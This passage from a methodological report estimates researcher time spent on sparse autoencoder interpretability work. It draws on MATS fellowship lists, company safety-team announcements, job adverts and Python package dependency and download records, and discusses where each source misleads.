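Several other programmes place researchers with mentors. SPAR and AI Safety Camp organise part-time projects, while LASR Labs, the Anthropic Fellows Program and the Astra Fellowship are full time. The hours matter more than the number of names. If a part-time programme lists 100 people who each work 10 hours a week, a quarter of full time, for 12 weeks, they contribute 100 × 12 × 0.25 = 300 person-weeks, or just under 6 person-years. If they worked full time for the same 12 weeks, they would contribute about 23 person-years.

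Shared mentors are a reason to combine these lists with care. Constellation, a Berkeley office for AI safety researchers, ran Astra at the same time as MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort. Some MATS mentors told Drew and colleagues that they would otherwise have mentored for another programme, and one fellow said they would otherwise have gone to Astra. Someone who attends MATS one year and Astra the next should appear twice in a sum of person-months but once in a headcount.

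### Where the lists mislead

#### Plans and finished work

Stream descriptions cover the work mentors hope to do. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked MATS for 223 fellows, nearly three times the number of places. Counting the projects that mentors proposed would have greatly overestimated the work done.

Fellows' plans also change. They submit a research plan halfway through the programme, so a title from the first week may describe something they dropped. Drew and colleagues suspected that fellows in the summer 2023 cohort had been "pivoting repeatedly or working on unpublishable work". Their evidence is indirect, since it comes from what fellows named as career obstacles. In that cohort, more fellows named their publication record at the end of the programme than at the start, while in the next cohort fewer did. That could have other causes, but it matched what MATS staff had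 seen.

A programme's stated plans can also be a poor guide to what its fellows work on. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs, was the subject of 37% of fellows' talks at the end of the winter 2023–24 cohort. MATS thought this was too much and said it would reduce the share. Yet 11 of the 38 papers that MATS lists for the next cohort are about SAEs, compared with 3 of 19 for the winter cohort. Interpretability as a whole may still have shrunk, but a forecast of SAE work based on the plan would probably have been too low.

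Lists of papers leave out projects that failed or were never published. The 38 papers from summer 2024 name 50 fellows from a cohort of about 90. The other 40 or so also worked for ten weeks, and some of them may have tried SAEs without getting results. The list for winter 2023–24 names 32 of 63 fellows, and the list for summer 2023 names 26 of 60.

#### The same person more than once

Seven people, including Aengus Lynch and Joseph Miller, appear as fellows on the paper lists of both winter 2023–24 and summer 2024. They may have attended twice, or MATS may have credited one stay to two cohorts.

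MATS's totals also suggest that some fellows took part more than once. The six cohorts from winter 2022–23 to summer 2025 add up to about 449 places, and there were two cohorts before them, since winter 2023–24 was the fifth. But when MATS opened applications for summer 2026, it gave its total as 446 fellows. Most likely, MATS counted each person once in that total, while the cohort sizes include returning fellows again, though two of the sizes are approximate.

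The same event can also be credited to different cohorts. According to MATS's summer 2024 page, one scholar from that cohort co-founded Decode Research. If that scholar is Joseph Bloom, the page conflicts with his own profile, which places him in the fifth cohort, the previous winter.

Names need checking by hand because a script that matched surnames could count one researcher as two people. Logan Smith, whom the LTFF paid for two years, is listed as "Logan Riggs" on the 2023 SAE paper and "Logan Smith" on a 2024 paper about SAEs trained on chess and Othello models.

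#### People whom another record already covers

The overlap between MATS extensions and grants is large. Drew and colleagues say that 42 fellows from winter 2023–24 applied to the LTFF to pay for their extension and that 30 succeeded. Those 30 fellows' time therefore appears both as grants and as MATS extensions.

A fellowship and a grant can cover the same months of work, as probably happened with Hoagy Cunningham's time on SAEs. He is the only author of the 2023 paper whom MATS marks as a fellow, and his cohort had a four-month extension. That October, the LTFF gave him a grant worth about five months at Smith's rate. The grant probably paid for the extension, so an estimate should count those months once.

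The overlap can also help show what a grant funded. Sviatoslav Chalnev received two LTFF grants for "interpretability", a purpose too broad to identify a method. MATS lists him as a summer 2024 fellow on a paper that uses SAE features to steer a language model, which makes it more plausible that some of the grant money paid for SAE work. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the grants came before the fellowship.

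Fellows may also appear on university lists, since 48% of the winter 2023–24 fellows were studying for a degree. Counts of doctoral students in interpretability and of MATS fellows would include some of the same people, so the estimator should decide in advance which record to use for them.

#### What alumni do next

MATS's lists end when the fellowship does, but some fellows keep working on the same method for years. MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, which would be roughly 360 of the 446. The announcement gives no response rate and doesn't define either field. If the figure came from a survey that half the alumni answered, and none of the others worked in either field, the true share would be 40%. That is an extreme case, but people who have left a field are often less likely to answer a survey about it.

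Wes Gurnee's career shows why a single percentage is hard to use for a research line. According to his MATS profile, he joined the winter 2022–23 cohort under Nanda and worked on extracting concepts from superposition, the problem SAEs were meant to solve. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons. His paper from the time doesn't count under the rule for SAE work because it used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a feature that the researcher has already chosen.

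Gurnee then finished a PhD at MIT and joined Anthropic's interpretability team, where he develops ways to extract circuits from large models. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. Anthropic's published work on circuits uses transcoders, which the rule includes, so his current job may well count. The profile alone isn't enough to confirm this or to estimate how much of his week goes to that work. An alumni survey would record him as working in AI safety either way.

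### SAE projects by cohort

The table counts SAE work in the four cohorts whose paper lists allow it, applying the rule for SAE work to each abstract. The whole-cohort column assumes that fellows without a listed paper worked on SAEs as often as those with one.

| Cohort | SAE papers | Fellows on them | Fellows on any listed paper | SAE fellows in the whole cohort, if similar | Person-months in the research phase |
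|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Summer 2023 | 1 of 18 | 1 | 26 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 3 of 19 | 6 | 32 | 12 | 14 to 27 |
| Summer 2024 | 11 of 38 | 16 | 50 | 29 | 37 to 67 |

Growth from none to at least 16 fellows in under two years fits the rise of the method elsewhere. The lower figures are fairly safe minimums for the number of fellows. The higher ones are probably too high, because fellows without a listed paper are more likely to have worked on governance or theory, where people publish differently. MATS says about a fifth of the summer 2023 cohort worked on mechanistic interpretability, so at most about 12 fellows worked on SAEs. For winter 2023–24, the 37% share of talks implies a maximum of about 23.

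MATS's *Winter 2023* page, which covers the 2022–23 cohort, lists only eight papers, so its count of zero for this research line is weak evidence. The count is still believable because that cohort finished months before the 2023 SAE paper came out.

The winter 2023–24 row includes a paper on transcoders with two fellows, Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski. Under the narrower definition, the row has two papers and four fellows.

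The hardest paper to place in the summer 2024 list is Patrick Leask's alternative to SAEs, which builds its dictionary of features from selected examples of a model's activations. The method trains no sparse network, so the count excludes the paper. Excluding it doesn't change the number of fellows, because Leask is also on other SAE papers.

The person-months overstate some fellows' time on SAEs because they count every fellow as full-time. Five of the 16 fellows in summer 2024 also have papers on other subjects in the same list. If those five spent half their time on SAEs, the lower figure would fall from 37 to 31 person-months. But if nine of the 16 continued for four months, in line with the winter's 57%, their extensions would add 36 person-months, about as much as the main programme.

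The lists also miss people who did SAE work just outside the programme. Aidan Ewart is a co-author of the 2023 SAE paper, but MATS does not mark him as a fellow on it. MATS lists him as a fellow in the next cohort, with papers on making models robust to attack and on removing knowledge from them. Anyone who combined his name on the SAE paper with his fellowship dates would wrongly count those ten weeks as SAE work.

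The 11 papers from summer 2024 have 34 authors in total, and 18 of them were not fellows in that cohort. Two of the 18, Bloom and Curt Tigges, had been fellows in earlier cohorts. A count based only on fellows would miss most of the other 16, who have to be found in another record.

The count stops just before the year to November 2025, the period that the Shallow Review's figure covers. Two cohorts fall in that year, with about 180 fellows in total. MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists no projects or papers, and the winter 2026 page does not give the cohort's size. If 18% of the 180 fellows had worked on SAEs, as in summer 2024 (16 of 90), that would be about 32 fellows and 75 person-months, excluding extensions.

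The true number for 2025 may be lower. Nanda or Arthur Conmy, another mentor from Google DeepMind, is an author on 7 of the 11 SAE papers from summer 2024, and DeepMind's interpretability team has since made SAEs a lower priority. The two mentors' later fellows probably worked on SAEs less as a result. To find out, an estimator would have to take the forty or so papers in the Shallow Review's SAE entry and check which authors were at MATS in 2025.

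## Company team announcements and job postings

Company researchers probably do a large part of the work on SAEs, but grant databases leave them out and fellowship lists show them only as mentors or co-authors. Their employers don't publish staff lists, so an outsider has to rely on team announcements, author lists, careers pages and the occasional answer to a reader's question. These sources can show quite well when a team changed direction, but they are poor evidence of how many people worked on a method.

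### What companies say about their safety teams

The best public headcount of a company safety team comes from Google DeepMind, whose AGI Safety and Alignment Team works on severe harms from advanced AI. In August 2024 the team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to that point. When a reader asked how large it was, the answer was that any figure from 30 to 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. That range excluded people working on present-day safety and on robustness to attack.

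The team grew 39% in 2023 and another 37% by August 2024. If it had 40 people by then, it had about 21 at the start of 2023 and 29 at the end. With steady growth, that comes to roughly 580 person-months over the 20 months. Multiplying 40 people by 20 months gives 800, which is almost 40% too high.

Only some of that time went to interpretability, and the team may not know how much went to any one method. In a February 2025 hiring post, Google DeepMind said it generally doesn't assign people to topics. Members choose their own projects, as long as they can find enough collaborators and persuade Rohin Shah, who leads the team, that the work could help. People can therefore start or stop working on SAEs without any announcement.

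The boundaries of the AGI safety team have also become less clear. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say that in 2024 the team did much of the work on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for severe risks, but that this work is now spread over "a huge number of teams across Google". A headcount of the team would have covered much of the work in 2024 but would miss a good deal of it now.

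OpenAI and Anthropic say less about their teams. In the table below, the OpenAI row comes from *Program Manager, Alignment*, a job advert from about March 2026, and the Anthropic row comes from Anthropic's careers page.

| Company | Date | Statement about its own team |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | 30 to 50 people in AGI safety, after growth of 39% in 2023 and 37% so far in 2024 |
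| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Two themes, AGI alignment (including interpretability) and frontier safety; no headcount |
| Google DeepMind | July 2026 | Seven research areas; no headcount |
| OpenAI | about March 2026 | An Alignment team whose priorities change with evidence, risks and the company's needs; no headcount |
| Anthropic | undated | An interpretability team that is adding research engineers and research scientists; no headcount |

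In its July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked each company to list its technical safety teams, distinguish product safety from longer-term research such as mechanistic interpretability, and give each team's approximate number of full-time equivalent technical staff (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Companies had to count each person once, under their main team, so someone who spends two days a week on interpretability would be counted there as either one person or none.

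According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI replied to its survey, while Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. One company answered the question about teams by saying the matter was confidential. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies answered the survey for the December edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The survey in *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still has a section on safety teams, so its appendix is a sensible place to look for newer company figures.

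Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the source of the figure of 50 to 100 FTE for SAEs, estimates that under 5% of employees at Anthropic and under 3% at Google DeepMind and OpenAI work on safety. These are upper limits from public information, so at a company with 3,000 employees, "under 3%" could mean 20 safety staff or 85. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg opinion column, suggested that the people focused on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred. That estimate is too coarse to divide by research method, and the company rows in Stephen McAleese's field-wide headcount are limited by the same lack of public information.

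#### Names, staff pages and departures

Names are easier to find than numbers. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, most of them with a lead, and names 29 people at Google DeepMind. As a rough check of coverage, the Google DeepMind list includes six of the eight authors credited on the company's March 2025 post on SAEs, but not Callum McDougall or Tom Lieberum. Arb Research claims only to give "some names", so the omissions aren't errors, but anyone who relied on the list to find the company's SAE researchers would miss a quarter of those authors.

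Numbers on a team page may not refer to people. On Anthropic's research page, the 35 for interpretability and 50 for alignment are article counts. Two copies of the page from different dates would still show how fast each team publishes. The Internet Archive, a free library of old web pages, often has such copies. Old copies of staff and team pages can also show roughly when a person was added or a team changed its name.

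Departures are harder to date than arrivals, because companies advertise job openings but rarely announce who has left. Often the only evidence is a new affiliation on someone's next paper, which may come out months after the move.

In a footnote to the February 2025 hiring post, Shah guessed that Anthropic's safety team was probably much larger than Google DeepMind's, and that OpenAI's had probably been about the same size as Google DeepMind's before people started to leave. The August 2024 range would put OpenAI's team at about 30 to 50 people before the departures and Anthropic's well above that. Shah works for a competitor and called the comparison hard to make, so these figures are useful mainly as a check on other estimates.

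### Google DeepMind's turn away from sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". Companies seldom announce a change of method so openly, so the post is a good test of how much an estimator can learn from such announcements.

The researchers had tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting users who wanted to do harm. Some of the harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safeguards. The standard tool for this task is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations. Smith and colleagues trained their classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. They expected a classifier that used only a few SAE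 features to handle the unfamiliar examples better, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns. The linear probe was nearly perfect. The SAE classifiers did worse, and even those that were almost perfect on familiar data lost accuracy on the unfamiliar examples.

The team said this result alone would not have changed its plans. Other groups had found SAEs disappointing for probing models, removing knowledge from them and steering them, and the successes mostly came from rather artificial settings.

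Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, drew a different conclusion in the comments. He argued that even SAEs that split activations perfectly might not beat ordinary probes at this task, so the experiment showed little about SAEs in particular. He agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's workings should probably change their minds. Because researchers elsewhere had reasons to continue, an estimator should apply the March 2025 date only to Google DeepMind's team.

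#### When the team changed direction

Even for Google DeepMind, March 2025 is probably a little late as the date of the shift away from SAEs. In August 2024 the team said it had recently focused on SAEs. An undated advert for a new applied interpretability subteam says the team has "recently de-prioritised" SAE research because of disappointing results. The advert seems to belong to the hiring round that closed at the end of February 2025. If so, the team made its decision between August 2024 and February 2025 and explained it publicly some weeks later.

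The announcement also doesn't mean that SAE work stopped. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were not committing to giving up on SAEs and could imagine returning to them. When a reader questioned a new training method in the post, one of the researchers replied that they would have checked it more thoroughly if they had been continuing with SAE work. That suggests a break, at least for the people involved. But Shah and Farquhar later described the change as moving "most of our effort" to other topics, and the team went on to release Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. This estimate's rule counts training those as SAE work.

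The new topics are also ambiguous. One was model diffing, or comparing two versions of a model to see what changed inside. Researchers can do this with crosscoders, which the rule includes, or with simple probes, which it excludes. The advert suggests the team prefers simpler methods, since it describes the team as fairly pessimistic about the SAE variants studied so far.

#### What the post implies in person-months

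The post lists eight authors but doesn't give how many people worked on SAEs before or after the change. The table estimates researcher time for the year to November 2025 under different assumptions about those eight. The middle column assumes that all eight worked on SAEs full time until the change. The last column assumes that Shah, who leads the whole safety team, and Neel Nanda, who leads its interpretability work, each spent a tenth of their time on SAEs.

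| When the eight stopped | All full time | Two leads at a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| End of January 2025 | 16 person-months | 12 person-months |
| End of March 2025 | 32 person-months | 25 person-months |
| End of March, then a fifth of their time until November | 45 person-months | 35 person-months |

The estimate ranges from 12 to 45 person-months, almost a factor of four, even though the names and the announcement date are public. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about when the change happened and how quickly. The estimate also leaves out anyone on the team who worked on SAEs but did not co-write the post.

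The post credits authors section by section. For example, Smith, Arthur Conmy and McDougall wrote the section on training SAEs for chat models, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and Conmy wrote the one on detecting harmful requests, so four of the eight authors appear to have done the main SAE experiments in those sections. Section credits are better evidence of who spent time on a method than a single author list, but they don't show how much time each person spent.

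Outside researchers whom the team mentors may also have continued working on SAEs. According to the February 2025 hiring post, about ten members of the safety team had supervised around 50 external researchers in the previous year, producing about 25 papers. Shah and Farquhar counted more than 70 pieces of external work over the two years to July 2026, and the team publishes a list of most of them. Checking which of those papers use SAEs would show whether the mentees changed direction when the team did.

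### Counting company papers

Published papers are another source on what companies work on. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams collected papers on safe AI development released by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if the company had published it on its website or if its first author gave the company as an affiliation. To find papers by affiliation, they searched a preprint server for safety-related terms in titles and reviewed the results by hand. They placed each paper in the best-fitting of 11 categories.

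The mapping covers 80 papers. The largest category, with 31, was better ways to train models on human feedback, and mechanistic interpretability came second with 19 (24%). Two categories had no papers. One was methods for controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, which had become a major area of Google DeepMind's safety work by July 2026. The mapping is best treated as a historical record of what companies published before mid-2024.

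Paper counts are also hard to convert into researcher time, because some papers take much more work than others. The 19 interpretability papers would represent 114 person-months if each took 6, but 1,140 if each took 60. The share of papers may also be a poor measure of the share of effort. Delaney and colleagues note that companies can publish interpretability research with relatively little risk but have reasons to hold back some work on resisting attacks. Interpretability therefore probably received less than 24% of the companies' safety effort.

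The method misses unpublished research and research that companies release in other forms. It would have excluded Google DeepMind's post on SAEs, which the team published informally because the results didn't seem suited to a paper. Arb Research lists the post among the company's outputs, so the work would appear in one source but not the other. The first version of the mapping also left out some relevant papers because of a coding error, which the researchers corrected in September 2024.

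In a later, larger count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found 1,178 safety and reliability papers, 383 of them from companies, among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The sample covers six US universities and five companies, adding Meta and Microsoft to the original three. The count can't show growth since the earlier mapping because it uses a much broader definition of safety, which includes bias and problems that arise after a product's release. It also reuses some of the same data. Its main source, the publication database OpenAlex, contains no Anthropic papers, so the researchers took those from Anthropic's website and the earlier dataset.

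The main improvement for estimating researcher time is splitting credit for each paper among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. This reduces the sample by around two-fifths. It should represent joint work more fairly than the first-author rule, but it still assumes that every author contributed equally.

Suppose two MATS fellows write a paper with a mentor from Google DeepMind. The company gets no credit under the first-author rule and a third under fractional credit. MATS's survey of fellows found that mentors spend an average of 3 hours a week with each fellow. At that rate, if each fellow works 40 hours a week, the mentor supplies 6 of the 86 hours, or 7%. The mentor's own reading and thinking would raise that figure, but probably not to a third. Papers like this are common at Google DeepMind, so counting them in full or in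 part can noticeably change the estimate of its staff's time.

### Job postings as evidence of hiring plans

A job posting shows that an employer intended to hire someone. It may mention a method months before the new employee publishes anything, and it sometimes shows how the employer expects them to divide their time. But employers cancel some postings and hire several people through others, so the number of postings is only a rough first estimate of the number of hires.

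#### Collecting and reading adverts

The first step is to save a dated copy of each advert, because employers edit and delete them. In February 2025 a reader pointed out that Google DeepMind's hiring post and job listing gave different deadlines for the same round. The team edited the post and said it would keep the form open until the later deadline and probably somewhat longer. Someone who saved only the first version of the post would have the wrong closing date.

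The next step is to remove duplicates. OpenAI's advert for an alignment program manager seems to appear on both a legal technology job board and Teal, where it is titled *Program Manager, Alignment*. The legal technology board gives the salary as "$2K – $2K" a year, which must be an error. A script that compared salaries or categories could count the two copies as separate jobs, so it is safer to compare the employer, the team and the list of duties. A single hiring round can also have several application links. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) gives one link for the US and another for the UK, both for the same round.

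An advert's posting date can be uncertain. A June 2026 copy of the legal technology board lists OpenAI's post as "posted 3 months ago", which suggests March. Another job board uses dates such as "4/3/2026", which could mean 3 April or 4 March. Anyone hired also starts research well after the posting date. Farquhar and Shah say that their hiring process usually takes at least a couple of months, and Google DeepMind's 2025 round invited applications from people who couldn't start until the second half of the year. Someone hired through that round could have contributed between one and eight person-months in 2025.

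The estimator has to read the whole text of an announcement or posting to identify the method. A keyword search for "sparse autoencoder" (SAE) would find Google DeepMind's advert for its applied interpretability subteam, but the advert mentions SAEs mainly as a method that simpler techniques may outperform. Counting it as SAE hiring would misrepresent the team's plans. The advert is still useful for estimating time because it describes the subteam's initial staffing and the new hire's workload. The subteam would begin with the new hire and Conmy, and the new hire would spend about half their time on new research and half on implementing existing methods.

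#### From adverts to people

Some job postings don't correspond to an open position. Anthropic kept a posting online for a research manager on its interpretability team but stated in it that no such positions were open. The posting is still evidence that the team was growing, because it invited engineers and scientists to apply, but it shouldn't count as a manager's post.

Other adverts each cover several jobs. In 2025 Google DeepMind planned to hire mostly engineers at first, then use the same applications for more hiring later in the year. Its July 2026 post advertised multiple roles across all its research areas under the general title "member of technical staff". Neither the title nor the number of adverts shows how many people would work on interpretability, let alone on SAEs.

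A simple calculation shows how quickly these uncertainties add up:

people on the method = distinct adverts × hires per advert × share of posts filled × share of hires who work on the method

Suppose an estimator finds ten distinct adverts for interpretability jobs. If each advert is for one hire, half the posts are filled and a tenth of the hires work on SAEs, the estimate is 0.5 people working on SAEs. If each advert is for three hires, 90% of the posts are filled and half the hires work on SAEs, the estimate is 13.5 people, or 27 times as many. These inputs are illustrative, but none is extreme. Job adverts are better for checking whether a company was interested in a method at a certain time than for estimating how many people used it.

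Many hires do not come from adverts. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and published a summary of their impressions, which it says is not a quantitative study. Interviewees said the strongest evidence for hiring someone was having worked with them or a recommendation from a trusted colleague. Large AI companies also rely heavily on existing employees for jobs that put safety methods into products, and these moves may leave no public trace.

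The same interviews suggest that some posts stay empty because many organisations lack senior researchers to supervise new staff, so they accept only people who need little help. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount limits prevented it. A long-running advert can therefore mean that a team is expanding quickly, that it can't find a suitable candidate, or that nobody has taken the page down.

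#### Job boards as a dataset

Job boards are the closest thing to a dataset of AI safety vacancies, but they define safety very broadly. AI Safety Careers listed 504 active roles in May 2026, including jobs at $15 to $75 an hour for red-teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave. People paid hourly for this may work only a few hours a week. Another board listed a Salesforce administrator at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, alongside a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

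The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours runs a more established board with a similar limitation. It helps people find vacancies that are open now, but an estimator needs to know when each one opened and closed. Saving the board every month would provide those dates and show which adverts stay up for a year. This would work for future hiring, but for 2023 to 2025, when SAE research grew fastest, an estimator would have to rely on whatever copies someone saved.

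### When AI systems do some of the research

Even a perfect staff list would be a weaker guide to research output in 2026 than in 2023. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with under 1% in February. Anthropic defined this measure and used its own models to make the ratings. Others may define leading a piece of work differently, so the increase is probably more informative than the exact percentage.

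Farquhar and Shah say that Google DeepMind's engineering interviews allow coding agents and that they expect most candidates who don't use them to fail. Some company teams told MATS Research that their processes had "completely changed" in three years. Interviewees also said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who tend to accept poor code. The output of a person-month therefore varies more between people than it used to, which a headcount doesn't show.

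Subtracting 26% from Anthropic's person-months to correct for this would undercount the researchers' time. Ten researchers who worked full time in August contributed ten person-months, whoever led their projects. Counting Claude as extra staff would also be a mistake. Dividing ten by 0.74 gives 13.5, which credits Claude with the work of 3.5 people, but Anthropic's percentage measures how much of the work Claude led, not how much human time it replaced.

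The same problem arises when comparing people with AI systems. Anthropic has compared the results of its automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that do alignment research, with ideas from 28 people. A headcount would include those people as 28 contributors. If each had spent a day on their ideas, they would have contributed about 1.4 person-months, and the AI systems would have contributed none, no matter how many experiments they ran.

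An estimate from public records should therefore be presented only as a measure of human working time. It can give the number of person-months spent on SAEs between two dates, but it shouldn't treat a person-month in 2026 as the same amount of research as one in 2023. If AI systems did a substantial part of the work, the estimate should describe their share separately, with the source of the figure and the company's definition. AI's share matters less for SAE research up to November 2025, because by Anthropic's own measure Claude led less than 1% of the company's research and development three months later, although researchers were already using AI tools to write code.

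## Code repositories and software dependency records

Team announcements can date a change of direction to within a few months, but they seldom name everyone involved. Public code is a more exact record. Many SAE researchers keep their code on GitHub, where each repository has a history of commits, which are saved changes with an author and a time. The difficulty is finding the repositories that belong to the SAE line and working out how many people worked on them. The software packages that SAE researchers share are a good place to start.

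### How a package declares what it needs

A package is a bundle of code that other people can install with one command. PyPI is the main public site for packages in Python, the language of most machine learning research. Many packages depend on others. SAELens, a library for training and analysing SAEs, depends on 14, according to the *sae-lens* page on DepScope, a site that collects package data. One of these is TransformerLens, a library for inspecting the internals of language models.

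A project lists the packages it needs in a manifest, which in Python is often a text file named requirements.txt. The line "sae-lens>=6.0.0" means the project needs version 6.0.0 or later of the sae-lens package. A lock file gives the exact version of every package, including those that other packages need.

GitHub's *Secure at every step* (2020) explains how the company builds its dependency graph. GitHub parses the manifests and lock files in each repository and links the repository to every package they name. It also infers which repository produces which package, so it can follow the links backwards and list a package's dependents.

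deps.dev, a Google service, computes dependents for published packages instead of repositories. PyPI's download logs come from the installation itself. When someone installs SAELens, the installer also requests the packages that SAELens declares, unless the computer already has copies, and PyPI logs each request.

| Record | What one unit is |
|---|---|
| GitHub's dependents list | A public repository or package that declares the package |
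| deps.dev | A published version of a package that needs it, directly or through another package |
| PyPI download logs | One request for a package file |
| Contributor count | An account that has changed the library's own code |

Counts of repositories, packages and downloads do not equal the number of researchers, because one researcher can own five repositories, share a sixth with three colleagues, publish no packages and download SAELens forty times in a week.

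The GitHub and deps.dev records differ most for research code. deps.dev's *Enumerating dependents using BigQuery* suggests that the number of dependents may indicate how widely people have adopted a package, and gives react, a JavaScript library for building web pages, as an example with tens of thousands. This measure works for software that other packages build on, but the code behind a research paper is usually kept in a repository and not published as a package, so a package index misses most of it.

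GitHub's list of dependents is closer to what an estimator needs, but it covers only public repositories, according to GitHub's *About the dependency graph*. The "Used by" number on a repository's front page appears only when more than 100 repositories depend on the package. A small library without that number may still have dozens of dependents in the full list.

### Public figures for the main libraries

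SAELens is the most useful library for this estimate because it does little besides SAE work. TransformerLens and nnsight, a package for reading and changing the internals of deep learning models, support interpretability research in general.

The next table gives public figures for all three. The June 2024 rows come from the *sae-lens* and *nnsight* pages of Ecosyste.ms, an open package index, and the April 2025 data come from its *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* page. The 2024 contributor counts come from the *sae-lens* and *transformer-lens* pages of Snyk, a software security company. The December 2025 count comes from Decode Research's GitHub page for the library, *SAE Lens*. The 2026 downloads come from DepScope, including its *transformer-lens* page.

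| Library | Date read | Downloads | Dependent packages | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAELens | June 2024 | 2,577 in a month | 2 | – |
| SAELens | December 2024 | – | – | 50 |
| SAELens | April 2025 | 16,800 in a month | 2 | – |
| SAELens | December 2025 | – | – | 58 |
| SAELens | 1 May 2026 | 18,241 in a week | – | – |
| TransformerLens | September 2024 | – | – | 90 |
| TransformerLens | 30 April 2026 | 19,350 in a week | – | – |
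| nnsight | June 2024 | 2,970 in a month | 2 | – |

The nnsight row is more than two years old, so it is weak evidence of how much people use the library today. Ecosyste.ms also found only one repository that depended on nnsight in June 2024, almost certainly an undercount for a package with 155 stars (GitHub's bookmarks).

Contributor counts come closest to counting people, but they are cumulative, so someone who fixed a typo in 2024 and never returned is still one of the 58. The count also mixes very different amounts of work. The documentation's recommended citation, Bloom, Tigges and colleagues (2024), *SAELens*, has four authors, and the other contributors presumably did much less. Most people who use a library never change its code, so the count omits them. In November 2025, the GitHub page for Decode Research, the organisation behind SAELens, listed no public members, although the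 library had about 1,000 stars and 196 forks, which are copies of the repository under other accounts.

#### Libraries that serve more than one field

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source library for evaluating language models, is a much weaker guide to safety research. Anyone who wants to test a language model can use it, including a company that checks whether its customer service bot gives correct answers. A library's value for an estimate depends on two shares, as this formula shows:

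people on the line ≈ people found through the library × share of them on the line ÷ coverage

As an illustration, if an estimator finds 60 people through SAELens and believes that 80% to 100% of them do SAE research, the estimate is 48 to 60 people before the correction for coverage. If the estimator finds 600 people through Inspect and believes that 10% to 50% of them do safety research, the estimate is 60 to 300, and that range would stay wide however carefully someone counted the 600. TransformerLens and nnsight fall in between, because most of their users probably do interpretability research and only some of those use SAEs.

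### What a download count measures

Downloads are the easiest figure to find and the worst one for estimating researcher time. Monthly downloads of SAELens grew 6.5 times between June 2024 and April 2025, while the number of packages that depend on it stayed at two. By May 2026, downloads had grown another 4.7 times to about 79,000 a month, though this is converted from a weekly figure on a different site, which may count differently. That growth came in the year after Google DeepMind announced that it was deprioritising SAEs, and the number of contributors grew by only 16% during 2025, so downloads do not seem to track the number of researchers.

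Automated tests probably explain some of the gap. Many software projects run tests on every proposed change, and each run may reinstall all the packages. In *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration*, a discussion among Python developers, one participant described projects that trigger perhaps hundreds of downloads a day this way. At 200 a day, 13 such projects would produce as many downloads as SAELens gets in total.

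Frequent releases also increase downloads from the same users, because an installer can reuse a saved copy of an old version but has to download each new one. SAELens had 239 versions by May 2026, 107 more than in April 2025, while TransformerLens had 63. Some of these versions change nothing for users. SAELens 6.20.1 came out one day after 6.20.0, and the only change listed in Decode Research's *Releases* (2025) is to how the package is published to PyPI.

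Downloads of different libraries also overlap. SAELens needs TransformerLens, so installing SAELens on a new computer downloads both. If every SAELens download came with a TransformerLens download, SAELens would account for 94% of TransformerLens's weekly downloads. The real share is probably lower because many computers already have TransformerLens, but adding the two totals would still count many installations twice.

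Download counts are also unreliable for comparing libraries. In April 2025, dictionary-learning, another SAE library, had 253 GitHub stars and SAELens had 313, so the two seemed about equally popular. But dictionary-learning had only 194 monthly downloads from PyPI, one eighty-seventh as many as SAELens. It had been on PyPI for only about two months, and many of its users probably copied the code from GitHub.

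Sites count downloads differently. Mirrors, servers that copy all of PyPI for other users, also generate requests. PyPI Stats, a site that publishes download counts, leaves known mirrors out of its breakdowns. According to the site, mirrors are likely to hide real users of common packages and inflate the numbers for less common ones, which would include SAELens. According to *PyPI in the face*, a 2025 talk on misleading download statistics, the numbers on another site, Pepy, are higher than those on PyPI Stats. A zero can also be a missing value. For example, DepScope's page for SAELens 6.43.0 gives 18,241 weekly downloads, while its data record for the same version gives 0.

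The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* warns that totals in the logs from before 26 July 2018 are about ten times too low. This does not affect the SAELens counts, because the package first appeared on PyPI in 2024.

Because of these problems, an estimate of researcher time should exclude downloads. Download counts can show that people still use a library, or that use rose sharply after some event, as long as every count comes from the same site.

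### From repositories to people

Dependents take more work than downloads, but they lead to names and dates. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the public repositories that import the package. Start from GitHub's dependents and add the results of a code search for "import sae_lens" and "from sae_lens".
2. Remove coursework, abandoned tests and forks without changes of their own.
3. Read what is left and apply the inclusion rule for the SAE line.
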